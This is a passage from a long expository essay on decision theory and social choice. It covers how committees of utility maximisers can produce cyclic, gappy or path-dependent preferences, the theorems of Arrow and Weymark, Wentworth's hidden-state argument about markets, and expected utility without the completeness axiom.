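A seller can exploit this cycle. If the committee holds C and every member would pay a dollar from the joint account for an option they prefer, majorities will approve paid trades from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C. The committee then holds C again but has $3 less, which all three members consider worse than where they started. No seller could do this to any of the members individually. Under the unanimity rule, the committee would refuse all three trades, because at least one member objects to each.

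A committee can avoid the loop by dropping an option as soon as it loses a vote. But Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that whoever sets the order of the votes then chooses the winner. Someone who wants B can put A against C first. C wins that vote and then loses to B.

The losses can be much larger when a committee divides money. Suppose three members have $33 each and care only about their own shares. An outsider proposes shares of $40, $40 and $0, and members 1 and 2 vote for it. He then proposes $41, $0 and $1, which members 1 and 3 prefer, and finally $0, $1 and $2, which members 2 and 3 prefer. After three votes the members have $3 between them and the outsider has the other $96. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that when options vary along several dimensions, a series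 of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other.

### A majority can produce any pattern

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) shows that majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs of options. The construction adds two committee members for each strict preference. For x ≻ y on a menu that also contains z and w, one new member ranks the options x, y, z, w and the other ranks them w, z, x, y. Both put x above y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Each strict preference therefore wins by two votes. A pair with no strict preference gets no members, so its vote is tied.

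With ten options and no gaps, this takes 90 members, and every vote goes 46 to 44. According to *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, Stearns later found a construction that needs only as many members as there are options. Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, extends McGarvey's theorem to many other voting rules, provided that they treat all options alike and no voter has much power. Under every rule he covers, one side wins whenever the voters split in two, so his result does not cover the unanimity rule.

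An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore also be a committee of utility maximisers, if the members vote by majority. This makes it much less informative to describe an agent as such a committee. If an agent may prefer either option in a pair or have a gap between them, there are 729 possible patterns of preference among four options. Majority committees can produce all 729, while unanimous committees can produce only the 219 that are transitive.

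### Cycles from several criteria

A majority committee is a more informative model of an agent if the observer knows who the members are before seeing the choices. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) treated a person's criteria as the members. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
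|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Someone who always picks the candidate who is better on two of the three criteria will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Seventeen students chose in a circle, all in this direction. If their cycles had come from careless answers, with both directions equally likely, the chance of this happening would be about one in 131,000.

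The other 45 students had no cycle, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. May concluded that utility theory can't describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 17 students who made imaginary choices and couldn't answer that two candidates were equally good. But the direction of the cycles is good evidence that these students were counting criteria.

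In an experiment published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the questions two months later. He found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second. This indicates carelessness, because stable majority preferences would have produced the same cycles both times.

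Later research on gambles gives majority rule little support as a general account of choice. *Risky decision making* (2016) discusses tests of regret theory, the theory that people choose between gambles partly by anticipating regret. The tests did not find the violations that the theory predicts, even in experiments where a general model that includes majority rule implied that they should appear.

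Even a stable cycle may have some other cause. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer, from work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by less than three points, he picks the more experienced one; otherwise he picks the higher scorer. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 115, 117 and 119, and seven, three and no years of experience. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because their scores differ by four points. He isn't counting criteria, although McGarvey's construction would supply a majority committee that makes the same choices.

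### Why unanimity is special

A committee could try to prevent cycles by requiring more than a simple majority. In a cycle of k options, each member can agree with at most k − 1 of the k steps, because agreeing with all of them would make its own ranking circular. So if every step needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, there aren't enough votes to complete the cycle.

For example, suppose five members choose among three options and any change needs four votes. A cycle would take three changes and therefore twelve votes, but each member would support at most two of those changes, which gives at most ten votes. The committee therefore never cycles, even though no member has a veto.

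This protection disappears when the menu is longer. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who prefers one option to another if it is better on at least eleven of twelve criteria. Suppose the first criterion ranks twelve options from 1 to 12, and each later criterion moves the previous one's top option to the bottom. Option 1 then beats option 2 on eleven criteria, option 2 beats option 3 on eleven, and so on until option 12 beats option 1 on eleven. The same construction works for any number of members, so only unanimity is safe on every menu. Long menus are common in practice, since each price at which the agent could have an option counts as a separate option.

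Thresholds below unanimity can also produce preferences that are acyclic but not transitive, which a unanimity rule cannot do. Suppose one of the five members ranks the options z, x, y, another ranks them y, z, x, and the other three rank them x, y, z. Four members prefer x to y and four prefer y to z, but only three prefer x to z. If four votes are required, the committee will swap z for y and y for x, but not z for x.

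Kenneth Arrow's theorem gives a more general reason why unanimity stands out. He considered rules that turn the members' complete and transitive rankings of at least three options into a ranking for the group, and imposed three conditions:

1. The rule must work whatever rankings the members have.
2. If every member strictly prefers x to y, so must the group.
3. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how the members rank those two options.

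Arrow proved that if the group's ranking must also be complete and transitive, one member is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps all of this but allows the group to leave some pairs unranked. He proves that the committee must then contain an oligarchy. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, so does the group. If even one of them strictly prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y at least as high as x. So if two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences over x and y, the group leaves that pair unranked.

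To prove this, take the smallest set of members whose agreement always decides. Suppose some of them, the dissenters, prefer x to y, but the group ranks y at least as high as x. Add a third option w, which the dissenters rank between x and y and the rest of the set rank below both. Everyone outside the set ranks w above y. By the third condition, adding w does not affect how the group ranks x and y.

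The whole set prefers x to w, so the group does too. Since the group ranks y at least as high as x, it prefers y to w by transitivity. But only the non-dissenters in the set prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. Weymark uses a standard lemma that if some members prevail on one pair against everyone else, they can decide every pair. The non-dissenters would then be a smaller set whose agreement always decides, which is a contradiction.

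An oligarchy can have any number of members, and an oligarchy of one is a dictator. If the rule must treat all committee members equally, they must all be oligarchs. Weymark proves that the unanimity rule is the only possible rule if the committee must also prefer x to y whenever no member ranks x lower and at least one ranks it higher, and rank x and y as equal whenever every member does. A larger oligarchy gives more people a say but tends to leave more pairs unranked.

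Allan Gibbard had found a similar result in 1969 for complete rankings in which strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be. In his result, disagreements between oligarchs become ties. Weymark notes that if no member is indifferent between any two options, treating disagreements as ties does not change which options on a menu are undominated. The small-improvement test would still classify many of these ties as gaps, because adding a cent to one option need not end the disagreement.

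If the group's preferences need only be acyclic, the members' vetoes can be weaker, as in the committee of five that needs four votes. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that someone must still have a veto over every pair if there are at least four members and the rule is sensitive enough to individual votes. In particular, when the group is indifferent, it must come to prefer an option if one member moves in favour of it. The committee of five fails this condition because it is undecided at both two to three and three to two. Blair and Pollak (1982) keep Arrow's other conditions but don't assume this sensitivity. They show that when there are more options than members, some member can veto at least a certain share of the pairs, and that this share approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows.

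These theorems are about rules that must work for any set of rankings, but an agent with fixed members only needs a rule that works for their rankings. Suppose three members each have an ideal room temperature and prefer temperatures closer to it. Majority voting then never cycles, and the middle member's ideal beats every other temperature. So the theorems are a good reason to choose unanimity when designing a committee for unknown members, but much weaker evidence that a given brain or program uses it. The third condition also prevents the group from considering how strongly its members feel, so the group can't add up their utilities, which is what John Harsanyi proposed for choices under uncertainty.

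### Committees that nominate favourites

Trades involve two options at a time, but an agent may also face a whole menu. Suppose each committee member nominates its favourite option on the menu, and the agent may pick any nominee. This rule differs from unanimity. For example, suppose one member's favourite pizza is pepperoni, the other's is mushroom, and both rank half-and-half second. Neither member nominates half-and-half, so the agent can't pick it, even though there is no pizza that both members prefer to it.

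| Menu | Pepperoni member nominates | Mushroom member nominates |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni, mushroom | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Pepperoni, half-and-half | Pepperoni | Half-and-half |
| Mushroom, half-and-half | Half-and-half | Mushroom |
| All three | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

The half-and-half pizza is acceptable when only one of the other pizzas is available, but not when both are. Preferences between pairs can't explain this, because both options are acceptable on every menu of two. Under the unanimity rule, all three pizzas would be acceptable on the full menu, since no swap between them would please both members.

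Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski found in 1981 exactly which patterns of choice such committees can produce. Stewart (2020), in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability*, states their theorem for a finite set of options. Some committee of members with strict rankings fits the choices if and only if two conditions hold:

1. An option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when other options are removed.
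2. Removing only unacceptable options never makes another option acceptable.

A committee meets the first condition because a member's favourite on a large menu is still its favourite on a smaller menu that contains it. It meets the second because, if the only options removed are ones that nobody nominated, every member nominates the same option as before. The converse part of the theorem, that these two conditions guarantee a committee, is harder to prove.

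Suppose x is the only acceptable option among x, y and z, but both options are acceptable on every menu of two. This meets the first condition but not the second, because removing z makes y acceptable. No committee of this kind can produce these choices, because if everyone nominates x from the full menu, nobody will nominate y from the menu of x and y.

Stewart shows that such choices are possible if the members' own preferences need only be acyclic. One member could prefer x to z and z to y, with a gap between x and y. Another could prefer x to y and y to z, with a gap between x and z. An option is acceptable on a menu if at least one member prefers no other option on that menu to it. Only x is acceptable on the full menu, but both options are acceptable on every menu of two.

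The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a rule like nomination for people with unresolved conflicts of values. He held that an option is admissible if it is best on at least one evaluation that the person hasn't ruled out. Although this rule can seem harsh on compromises like the half-and-half pizza, someone who also takes seriously an evaluation that balances the two toppings in effect has a third committee member, who might nominate it.

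The two conditions together are equivalent to path independence, which Charles Plott introduced in 1973. It means that an agent can split a menu into parts, shortlist the acceptable options from each, and choose from the combined shortlists without changing the result. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) explain that without path independence, a firm choosing a set of contracts can end up with different ones depending on the order in which it reviews them. The firm may then regret rejecting an offer, and someone who controls the order can favour particular applicants.

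Finding the smallest nominating committee is easier than finding the smallest unanimous one. Kopylov (2019) gives a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of options when the number of members is fixed. According to a seminar abstract from UC Irvine (2019), the method can find a committee of k members from menus of at most k + 1 options. A two-member committee can therefore be found from menus of two and three options, as in the pizza example. Kopylov also finds that at least 95 percent of the choice patterns that fit a two-member committee fit only one such committee.

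### When the menu decides who chooses

Someone picks chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. If the dish picked is the only acceptable one each time, no nominating committee can produce these choices. Steak was acceptable on the longer menu, so it should stay acceptable without the frog's legs.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) explains such choices with several rankings, or rationales, only one of which has to apply to each menu. The diner could use one ranking when frog's legs are available and another when they aren't, which makes sense if frog's legs are a sign that the kitchen is good and the steak is worth ordering.

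With enough rationales, this method can explain any choices. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rationales are always enough for N options. If b is an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu, the rationales can be N − 1 rankings, each with a different one of the other options first and b second. When the agent chooses an option other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. When it chooses b, the menu must be missing some other option, and b is the best available option in the missing option's ranking. Kalai and colleagues also show that almost all patterns of choice need N − 1 rationales when N is large. An explanation of choices among ten options is therefore informative if it uses two rationales, but not if it uses nine, because nine can explain any choices.

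The number of rationales can still be a poor guide to how someone chooses. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs seven rationales for 100 slices, although his rule is simple. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale needs at least 41 for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter may be better described as balancing two opposed rankings, but their method applies only one ranking at a time. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies models that combine several utility functions by a fixed method. For one class of these models, about five "reasons" are generally enough to explain each "mistake", or departure from ordinary maximisation.

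### Working out the rule from the choices

An observer should start with pairs of options, offer each swap in both directions, and repeat the offers to separate stable preferences from mistakes. The observer can then use menus of three or more options to distinguish rules that produce the same choices from pairs.

| Stable pattern | Simplest rule that fits | Useful further test |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every pair, with no cycle | One utility maximiser | Add small amounts of money to look for hidden gaps |
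| Has gaps, but its strict preferences are transitive | Unanimity | Check that it refuses swaps across a gap in both directions |
| Swaps c for b and b for a, but not c for a | A threshold between a majority and unanimity | Offer longer menus, where cycles may appear |
| Swaps in a circle | Majority voting | Predict the direction of new cycles from known criteria |
| Accepts a compromise against either extreme, but not against both | Nominating favourites | Remove unacceptable options and see whether another becomes acceptable |
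| Changes its choice between two options when a third appears | Different rationales for different menus | Find out what the third option tells the agent |

These matches aren't equally strong evidence. A single stable cycle rules out unanimity, so unanimity gains some support each time an observer looks for a cycle and finds none. No pairwise choices can rule out majority voting, and no choices from menus can rule out multiple rationales unless the observer limits the number of rationales. Before accepting either description, an observer should identify the members or rationales independently and use them to predict choices the agent hasn't made yet, as May's table of candidates did for the students whose choices formed a cycle.

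## Systems whose preferences depend on their history

A committee with a fixed voting rule always responds to the same proposed swap in the same way, but many systems respond differently depending on how they reached their current state. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia.

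In DC he will swap a ticket to Boston for one to New York, and in Philadelphia he will swap a ticket to New York for one to Boston. An observer who records only which tickets he swaps will conclude that he prefers each city to the other, which is a cycle of two options.

Wentworth's remedy is to add the missing fact to the description:

1. Find an option after which the system's choices depend on how it got there. Split it into one state for each history that makes a difference.
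2. Repeat until the choices depend only on the current state. If the traveller's choice in DC also depended on where he was before DC, the DC states would need splitting again.
3. Draw the preferences between the new states and test them for cycles.
4. If there are none, and the preferences are transitive, build a committee for the enlarged menu.

A hidden state is a fact that affects a system's choices but doesn't appear in the outside description of its options. In this example, it is the city where the trip began. Splitting the options by this city gives four states with two preferences among them, which don't form a cycle.

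The traveller has no preference between "New York from DC" and "New York from Philadelphia", because no swap of tickets leads from one to the other. Wentworth treats this as a gap in the traveller's preferences, since he always stays in whichever of the two states he is in. A committee of two utility maximisers can represent the traveller's preferences, including this gap.

| State | Member 1 | Member 2 |
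|---|---|---|
| New York from DC | 4 | 2 |
| Boston from DC | 3 | 1 |
| Boston from Philadelphia | 2 | 4 |
| New York from Philadelphia | 1 | 3 |

Both members approve the two swaps that he makes, and one of them vetoes any change of starting point.

But this traveller doesn't need a committee. A single utility function that gives 1 to New York from DC and Boston from Philadelphia, and 0 to the other two states, predicts every choice he will face. The pizza agent turned down actual offers in both directions, whereas nobody can offer the traveller a different starting point. Hidden states create gaps in a system's preferences, but a gap is evidence for a committee only if the system could move between the states on either side and refuses to.

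The enlarged menu also doesn't protect him from every loss. Suppose his job takes him back and forth between DC and Philadelphia, and he carries an open ticket. He pays $1 in DC to change Boston to New York, then $1 in Philadelphia to change it back, so he loses $2 on every round trip. The proof that acyclic preferences are safe covers only changes that the agent accepts in a trade, but here his employer changes the hidden state between trades.

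### A system that notices it is cycling

A reader of the essay suggested that cycles are harmless if a system can detect them, because it then takes losses for only one or two rounds. Wentworth replied that such a system has no true cycles, because the state of the detector has changed by the time the system's visible holdings return to what they were.

The agent with preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, which pays $1 for each trade, might have an alarm that turns on when it returns to something it has held before. Once the alarm is on, the agent refuses all further trades. It starts with C, moves to B − $1 and then A − $2 with the alarm off, and ends with C − $3 and the alarm on. It cannot return to an earlier state, so giving these four states utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order, fits its choices.

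The agent still ends up $3 poorer than if it had never traded, even though the enlarged graph has no cycle. The proof that an acyclic agent can't return to its original option with less money relies on the agent preferring C to C − $3. That preference is missing from the enlarged graph because no trade can turn the alarm off again.

How much the agent loses depends on what the detector remembers. If the detector only stops the agent from repeating a loop, the agent can still lose money on a different one. Strict preferences among ten options can contain up to 40 loops of three options, which would cost the agent $120 at $3 per loop. An agent that loses its memory can also lose money on the same loops again.

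A better rule is to refuse anything the agent likes less than something it has already held. The agent then pays $1 for B but turns down A, because it prefers C to A and has already held C. It ends with B − $1, which it prefers to the C it started with. Rabinowicz's agent reached the same result through foresight when a refusal ended the trading, but this agent only has to remember what it has held.

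### When splitting explains too much

A cycle is a return to an earlier state, so no cycle can appear if every history counts as a new state. An agent that goes round the loop forever holds "C − $3 after three trades", later "C − $6 after six trades", and so on. The number of trades so far then works as a utility function, since it goes up with every trade the agent accepts. The agent's preferences therefore count as acyclic even if it has paid away all its money.

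This undermines Wentworth's reply that ruling out cycles is a serious constraint. If an analyst can split the options without limit, every pattern of accepted and declined swaps counts as acyclic, including the many that had a cycle before the split.

Wentworth's procedure already restricts when a state can be split. If a system would respond to every future series of offers in the same way after two histories, those histories belong to the same hidden state. (Computer scientists use this rule to find the smallest machine that produces a given behaviour.) The agent that pays forever responds to offers in the same way after a lap as before it. So its hidden state is the same both times, it prefers having C with the extra $3, and the cycle reappears.

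This restriction isn't enough on its own. Suppose an agent pays for a thousand laps and then stops. It will pay for two more laps after 998, but only one more after 999. Because the number of laps affects its later choices, the rule allows a separate state for each number. The agent therefore passes the test despite losing $3,000.

The analyst also has to decide which differences matter when counting losses. An alarm changes what the agent will do next, but it doesn't make C more valuable. Under Gustafsson's rule, outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. C − $3 is then worse than C whether the alarm is on or off, so both the thousand-lap agent and the one-lap agent have lost money. An analyst may therefore need two descriptions of the system, a detailed one to predict its choices and a coarser one to judge whether it has lost anything.

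Limiting the number of hidden states in advance makes the claim easier to test. With n goods and m hidden states there are mn combinations. If an agent returns to an earlier combination with less money, it has completed a cycle, so an agent without cycles can make at most mn − 1 paid trades. For three goods and an alarm that is on or off, the limit is five. A sixth paid trade would refute the description, as long as the hidden state changes only when the agent trades. Checking the hidden state directly, for example by reading a program's memory or the records of who owns which shares, is better still.

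### A market with two traders

Wentworth's main example of a hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders in a market. Suppose there are 10 units each of two goods, X and Y. The first trader always spends 80 percent of his wealth on X and 20 percent on Y, and the second does the reverse. If the first trader has a share s of the total wealth, the price of X in units of Y is

p = (0.2 + 0.6s) / (0.8 − 0.6s).

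The numerator is the fraction of all wealth that the traders spend on X, and the denominator is the fraction they spend on Y. Since there are equal amounts of the two goods, the ratio of these fractions is the price.

| | Equal wealth | First trader has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of X | 1 Y | 2.125 Y |
| First trader holds | 8 X, 2 Y | 9.41 X, 5 Y |
| Second trader holds | 2 X, 8 Y | 0.59 X, 5 Y |
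| Total | 10 X, 10 Y | 10 X, 10 Y |
| Offer to buy 0.1 X from the market for 0.15 Y | Accepts | Refuses |
| Offer to sell 0.1 X to the market for 0.15 Y | Refuses | Accepts |

The market's trade-off between X and Y depends on how wealth is divided, even when the totals are the same. With 10 units of each good, the trade-off is 1 Y per X with equal wealth and 2.125 with unequal wealth, and other divisions give anything from 0.25 to 4. A smooth utility function of the totals would have only one trade-off at that point. A function that isn't smooth can't represent the market's preferences either. The market accepts 0.15 Y for 0.1 X with equal wealth and refuses it with unequal wealth, but a function of the totals has to rank the result against the starting point the same way in both cases.

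No trader accepts a loss in either case. The first trader's spending pattern corresponds to the utility function 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y. He can make the sale himself when wealth is equal, which raises his utility by about 0.004, and the purchase when wealth is unequal, which raises it by about 0.002. The second trader's holdings don't change in either case. When the market refuses an offer, no division of the resulting goods would leave one trader better off and the other at least as well off. The market is therefore a unanimous committee whose options specify what each trader holds.

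An outsider also cannot drain the market once the traders have finished trading with each other. Suppose they accepted a series of offers that left the market with less of one good and no more of the other. Neither trader is worse off, so at the original prices each one's new goods must cost at least as much as his old ones. Otherwise he could have afforded something better than his old goods. But the market now has fewer goods in total, so together they cost less, which is a contradiction.

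The proviso matters a great deal. Suppose the first trader starts with 2 X and 8 Y, and the second with 8 X and 2 Y, so that each holds mostly what the other wants. A middleman who deals with them separately could keep about 5.6 units of each good, more than half the market's total, while leaving both traders as well off as before.

The same trade with an outsider can also lead to different prices inside the market, depending on which trader accepts it. Suppose an outsider offers the equal-wealth market 2 Y for 1 X. Either trader would gain by accepting, and either way the market ends up with 9 X and 12 Y. After the traders trade with each other again, X costs 1.6 Y if the first trader took the offer and 1.5 Y if the second did. An observer who knows only the totals can't predict the price.

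### The same prices in a different order

The order of past prices can also change the distribution of wealth. Suppose the equal-wealth market can trade any amount with the outside world at world prices. The price of X starts at 1 Y, rises to 2, then 4, and falls back to 1. At each price, each trader restores their usual 80/20 division of wealth between X and Y. If the price instead rises to 4 first and then falls to 2 and 1, the final distribution of wealth is different.

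| | Prices 1, 2, 4, 1 | Prices 1, 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader's final wealth | 12.96 | 12.24 |
| Second trader's final wealth | 12.24 | 12.96 |
| Total wealth | 25.20 | 25.20 |
| Market's final holdings | 12.82 X, 12.38 Y | 12.38 X, 12.82 Y |

The final prices and total wealth (measured in Y) are the same, but the market holds different goods. A single utility maximiser would make different choices in these two cases only if it was exactly indifferent between them. Wentworth claims that financial markets in general can end up with different portfolios at the same prices, because traders' wealth depends on the path.

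Nate Soares retells a debate with Wentworth on this subject in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In its example, traders called Alice and Bob exchange peppers and mushrooms. Soares notes that the example relies on unequal starting wealth and asks for a simple one that doesn't. The two price sequences provide one, since both begin with equally rich traders.

The dialogue also swaps Alice's and Bob's ratios of peppers to mushrooms. With the correct ratios, both would refuse the offer that Alice supposedly accepts, of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms when the market price is 30,000. But the dialogue is right that wealth can act as a hidden state.

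Soares objects that Wentworth is using the wrong set of outcomes. He argues that a market's preferences should be over who gets which goods, so that the distribution of wealth is no longer hidden. This is a way of splitting states, but the splitting has a natural stopping point because two states differ only if someone holds something different.

Even so, gaps remain, as Wentworth points out in the dialogue. Suppose one trade would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two trades together would leave Alice with two extra peppers and Bob with what he had. The market misses this gain unless, as Soares argues, the traders agree to share it.

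### The representative agent

Wentworth says economists call this lack of a market utility function the "nonexistence of a representative agent". A representative agent is a single utility maximiser that stands in for a whole group. Many models of national economies include one, and economists have long argued about when this is legitimate.

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a group's total demand depends only on prices and total income, and not on how the income is divided. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, explain that everyone's spending on each good must rise with income along a straight line of the same slope, so that an extra dollar goes on the same goods whoever receives it. The two traders fail this condition because the first spends 80 cents of an extra dollar on X and the second spends 20. The condition essentially requires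 people to have identical tastes and fixed spending proportions, or to spend any extra income on the same single good.

The requirements are weaker if the division of income is fixed. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proves that a group then has a utility function if its members' utility functions are concave, continuous and homogeneous, which here means that doubling the quantities doubles the utility. The members' tastes can differ. For the two traders, whose preferences can be written in this form, the group's utility function is

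(0.2 + 0.6s) ln X + (0.8 − 0.6s) ln Y.

There is a different utility function for each value of s, and the hidden state determines which one applies.

In practice people's incomes depend on prices, because they own goods and sell them. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu studied this case in the 1970s. Their results concern excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties necessarily carry over from individuals to the group:

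1. Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
2. Its total value is always zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
3. Only relative prices matter.

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, there are consumers with ordinary preferences whose total excess demand matches it at all prices above some small positive minimum. The group may therefore choose x when it could have had y, and on another occasion choose y when it could have had x, which no ordinary utility maximiser does. Mantel showed that this can happen even if every consumer divides spending among goods in proportions that don't depend on income.

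The two traders can produce this pattern if wealth shifts between them. Suppose the first has 80 percent of a total wealth of 20 when X costs 1.2 and Y costs 1. Together they buy 11.33 X and 6.4 Y. Later the second trader has the 80 percent and the prices are swapped, so they buy 6.4 X and 11.33 Y. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 19.01. The market therefore has a cycle under the test that Echenique and colleagues applied to grocery shoppers, although neither trader does. Some households in that study may have failed the test for a similar reason, if their members had different tastes and their relative influence over the shopping changed.

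Kirman concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". One reason is that a representative who matches a group's choices now may not match them after a policy change. He cites a model by Kupiec and Sharpe in which new rules on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, so a representative fitted to the market before the rules no longer fits it afterwards. Another is that if data contradict a model with a representative agent, it is hard to know whether the theory of behaviour is wrong or only the assumption that one agent can stand for everyone.

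Kirman also describes an example, constructed by Jerison in 1984, in which the representative makes the same choices as the group but prefers situation a to situation b when every member prefers b to a. So even if a group has a utility function, that function can be a bad guide to what is good for the group. This can't happen with a unanimous committee, since it prefers a to b only if no member prefers b.

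The economist Cochrane (2023) is less worried. He argues that the theorem justifying a representative agent may be a good approximation even if its assumptions are false, and that differences between people have never seemed to matter much in the end for the economy as a whole, though he would be happy to be proved wrong. The example of the two traders partly supports him. After the price of X rose fourfold and fell back, the richer trader had only about 51 percent of the wealth. With equal totals of X and Y, this would move the price of X from 1 Y to no more than about 1.035 Y. The approximation would be much worse if one trader lost most of his wealth.

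### Whether the general claim has a proof

Another reader of Wentworth's essay searched the economics literature with a colleague and reported finding no general proof that markets lack a utility function, only one paper that ruled out utility functions of a restricted form. A bounty for a better result had also produced nothing.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem is a restricted result of this kind. It is about an agent whose utility from the group's average allocation equals a weighted average of the members' utilities, for every possible allocation. Such an agent can exist only if everyone's utility is linear in the goods, with the same coefficients. But a market that fails this condition can still have a utility function. The two traders' logarithmic utilities aren't linear, yet Eisenberg's theorem gives them a group utility function for any fixed division of wealth.

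How much remains unproved depends on the exact claim. Economists showed long ago that some markets have no utility function over total quantities. Samuelson's *Social Indifference Curves* (1956) includes a proof that community indifference contours, which would show the totals a group ranks as equal, don't exist. Two years later, Eisenberg called it well known that a group's demand need not be rational if its members' utilities aren't homogeneous. *Social Welfare Function and Social Indifference Surfaces* (1971) contains an impossibility result like Arrow's for social choices based only on total quantities.

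Gorman's theorem comes close to a more general proof. If one utility function described a market however its wealth was divided, and always gave a single best bundle, total demand would depend only on prices and total income. This would require Gorman's condition to hold, but it fails for most groups with different tastes. The proof is incomplete because Gorman considered every possible division of income, and a market that starts from a particular division may be able to reach only some of the others.

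Kirman's definition of a "representative agent" requires only that a group's choices match those of some utility maximiser, so the economic literature is more directly relevant to Wentworth's claim than the reader thought. The reader was later 90 percent sure that economists use the term only for the idea that a market's preferences resemble a typical person's, which fits Jackson and Yariv's definition but not Kirman's.

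Wentworth also claims more broadly that a committee can represent any deterministic system that cannot be exploited, even if its preferences depend on its history. For a finite set of full states with transitive preferences, this follows from the theorem that guarantees a committee, but that theorem takes the full states as given. A more useful theorem would derive both the hidden states and the committee from only a system's visible behaviour and the assumption that nobody can exploit it. No one seems to have published such a theorem. It would have to limit the number of hidden states, because without a limit even the agent that pays forever has a utility function.

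## Committees when outcomes are uncertain

Most real choices are between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ranking of the outcomes doesn't settle these choices. Suppose someone ranks the pizza with both toppings above pepperoni and pepperoni above plain, and must choose between pepperoni for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. The numbers 3, 1 and 0 fit her ranking, and so do 3, 2 and 0. The coin toss averages 1.5 in both cases, which is better than pepperoni with the first set of numbers and worse with the second.

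A committee's choices between sure options also don't determine its choices between gambles. Both members of the pizza committee gave 1 to plain and 4 to both toppings, so a coin toss between those pizzas is worth 2.5 to each. The pepperoni member gives pepperoni 3, so that member vetoes swapping it for the toss. If both members gave 6 to the pizza with both toppings, the toss would be worth 3.5 to each and they would accept the swap, although their decisions about swaps between sure pizzas would stay the same.

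### The expected utility axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices between lotteries reveal numbers whose sizes matter. Write p ≽ q if the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q, and αp + (1 − α)r for the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to r otherwise. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
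2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Independence: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for any lottery r and any α strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse than q.

An agent meets all four conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. If plain has utility 0 and both toppings has utility 1, then pepperoni's utility is the probability p for which the agent is indifferent between pepperoni and a gamble that gives both toppings with probability p and plain otherwise.

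The main assumption is independence. The argument for it is that r is the same on both sides and happens only if p or q doesn't, so r shouldn't affect the comparison. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that the axiom would be a poor one for literal mixtures, such as coffee, milk and sugar, because the ingredients affect each other's taste. Someone who faces a lottery, by contrast, gets only one of the outcomes.

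### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the completeness axiom. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought that none of the axioms described people accurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a requirement of rationality. He developed a parallel theory without completeness.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes what Aumann was looking for: a single Richter–Peleg utility for lotteries, whose expected value respects every strict preference and every tie. As with sure options, it identifies an undominated choice but hides the gaps. (One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.)

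To recover the gaps takes a set of utilities. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the standard theorem in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, states and extends it. With finitely many outcomes, preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, Independence and a form of continuity exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

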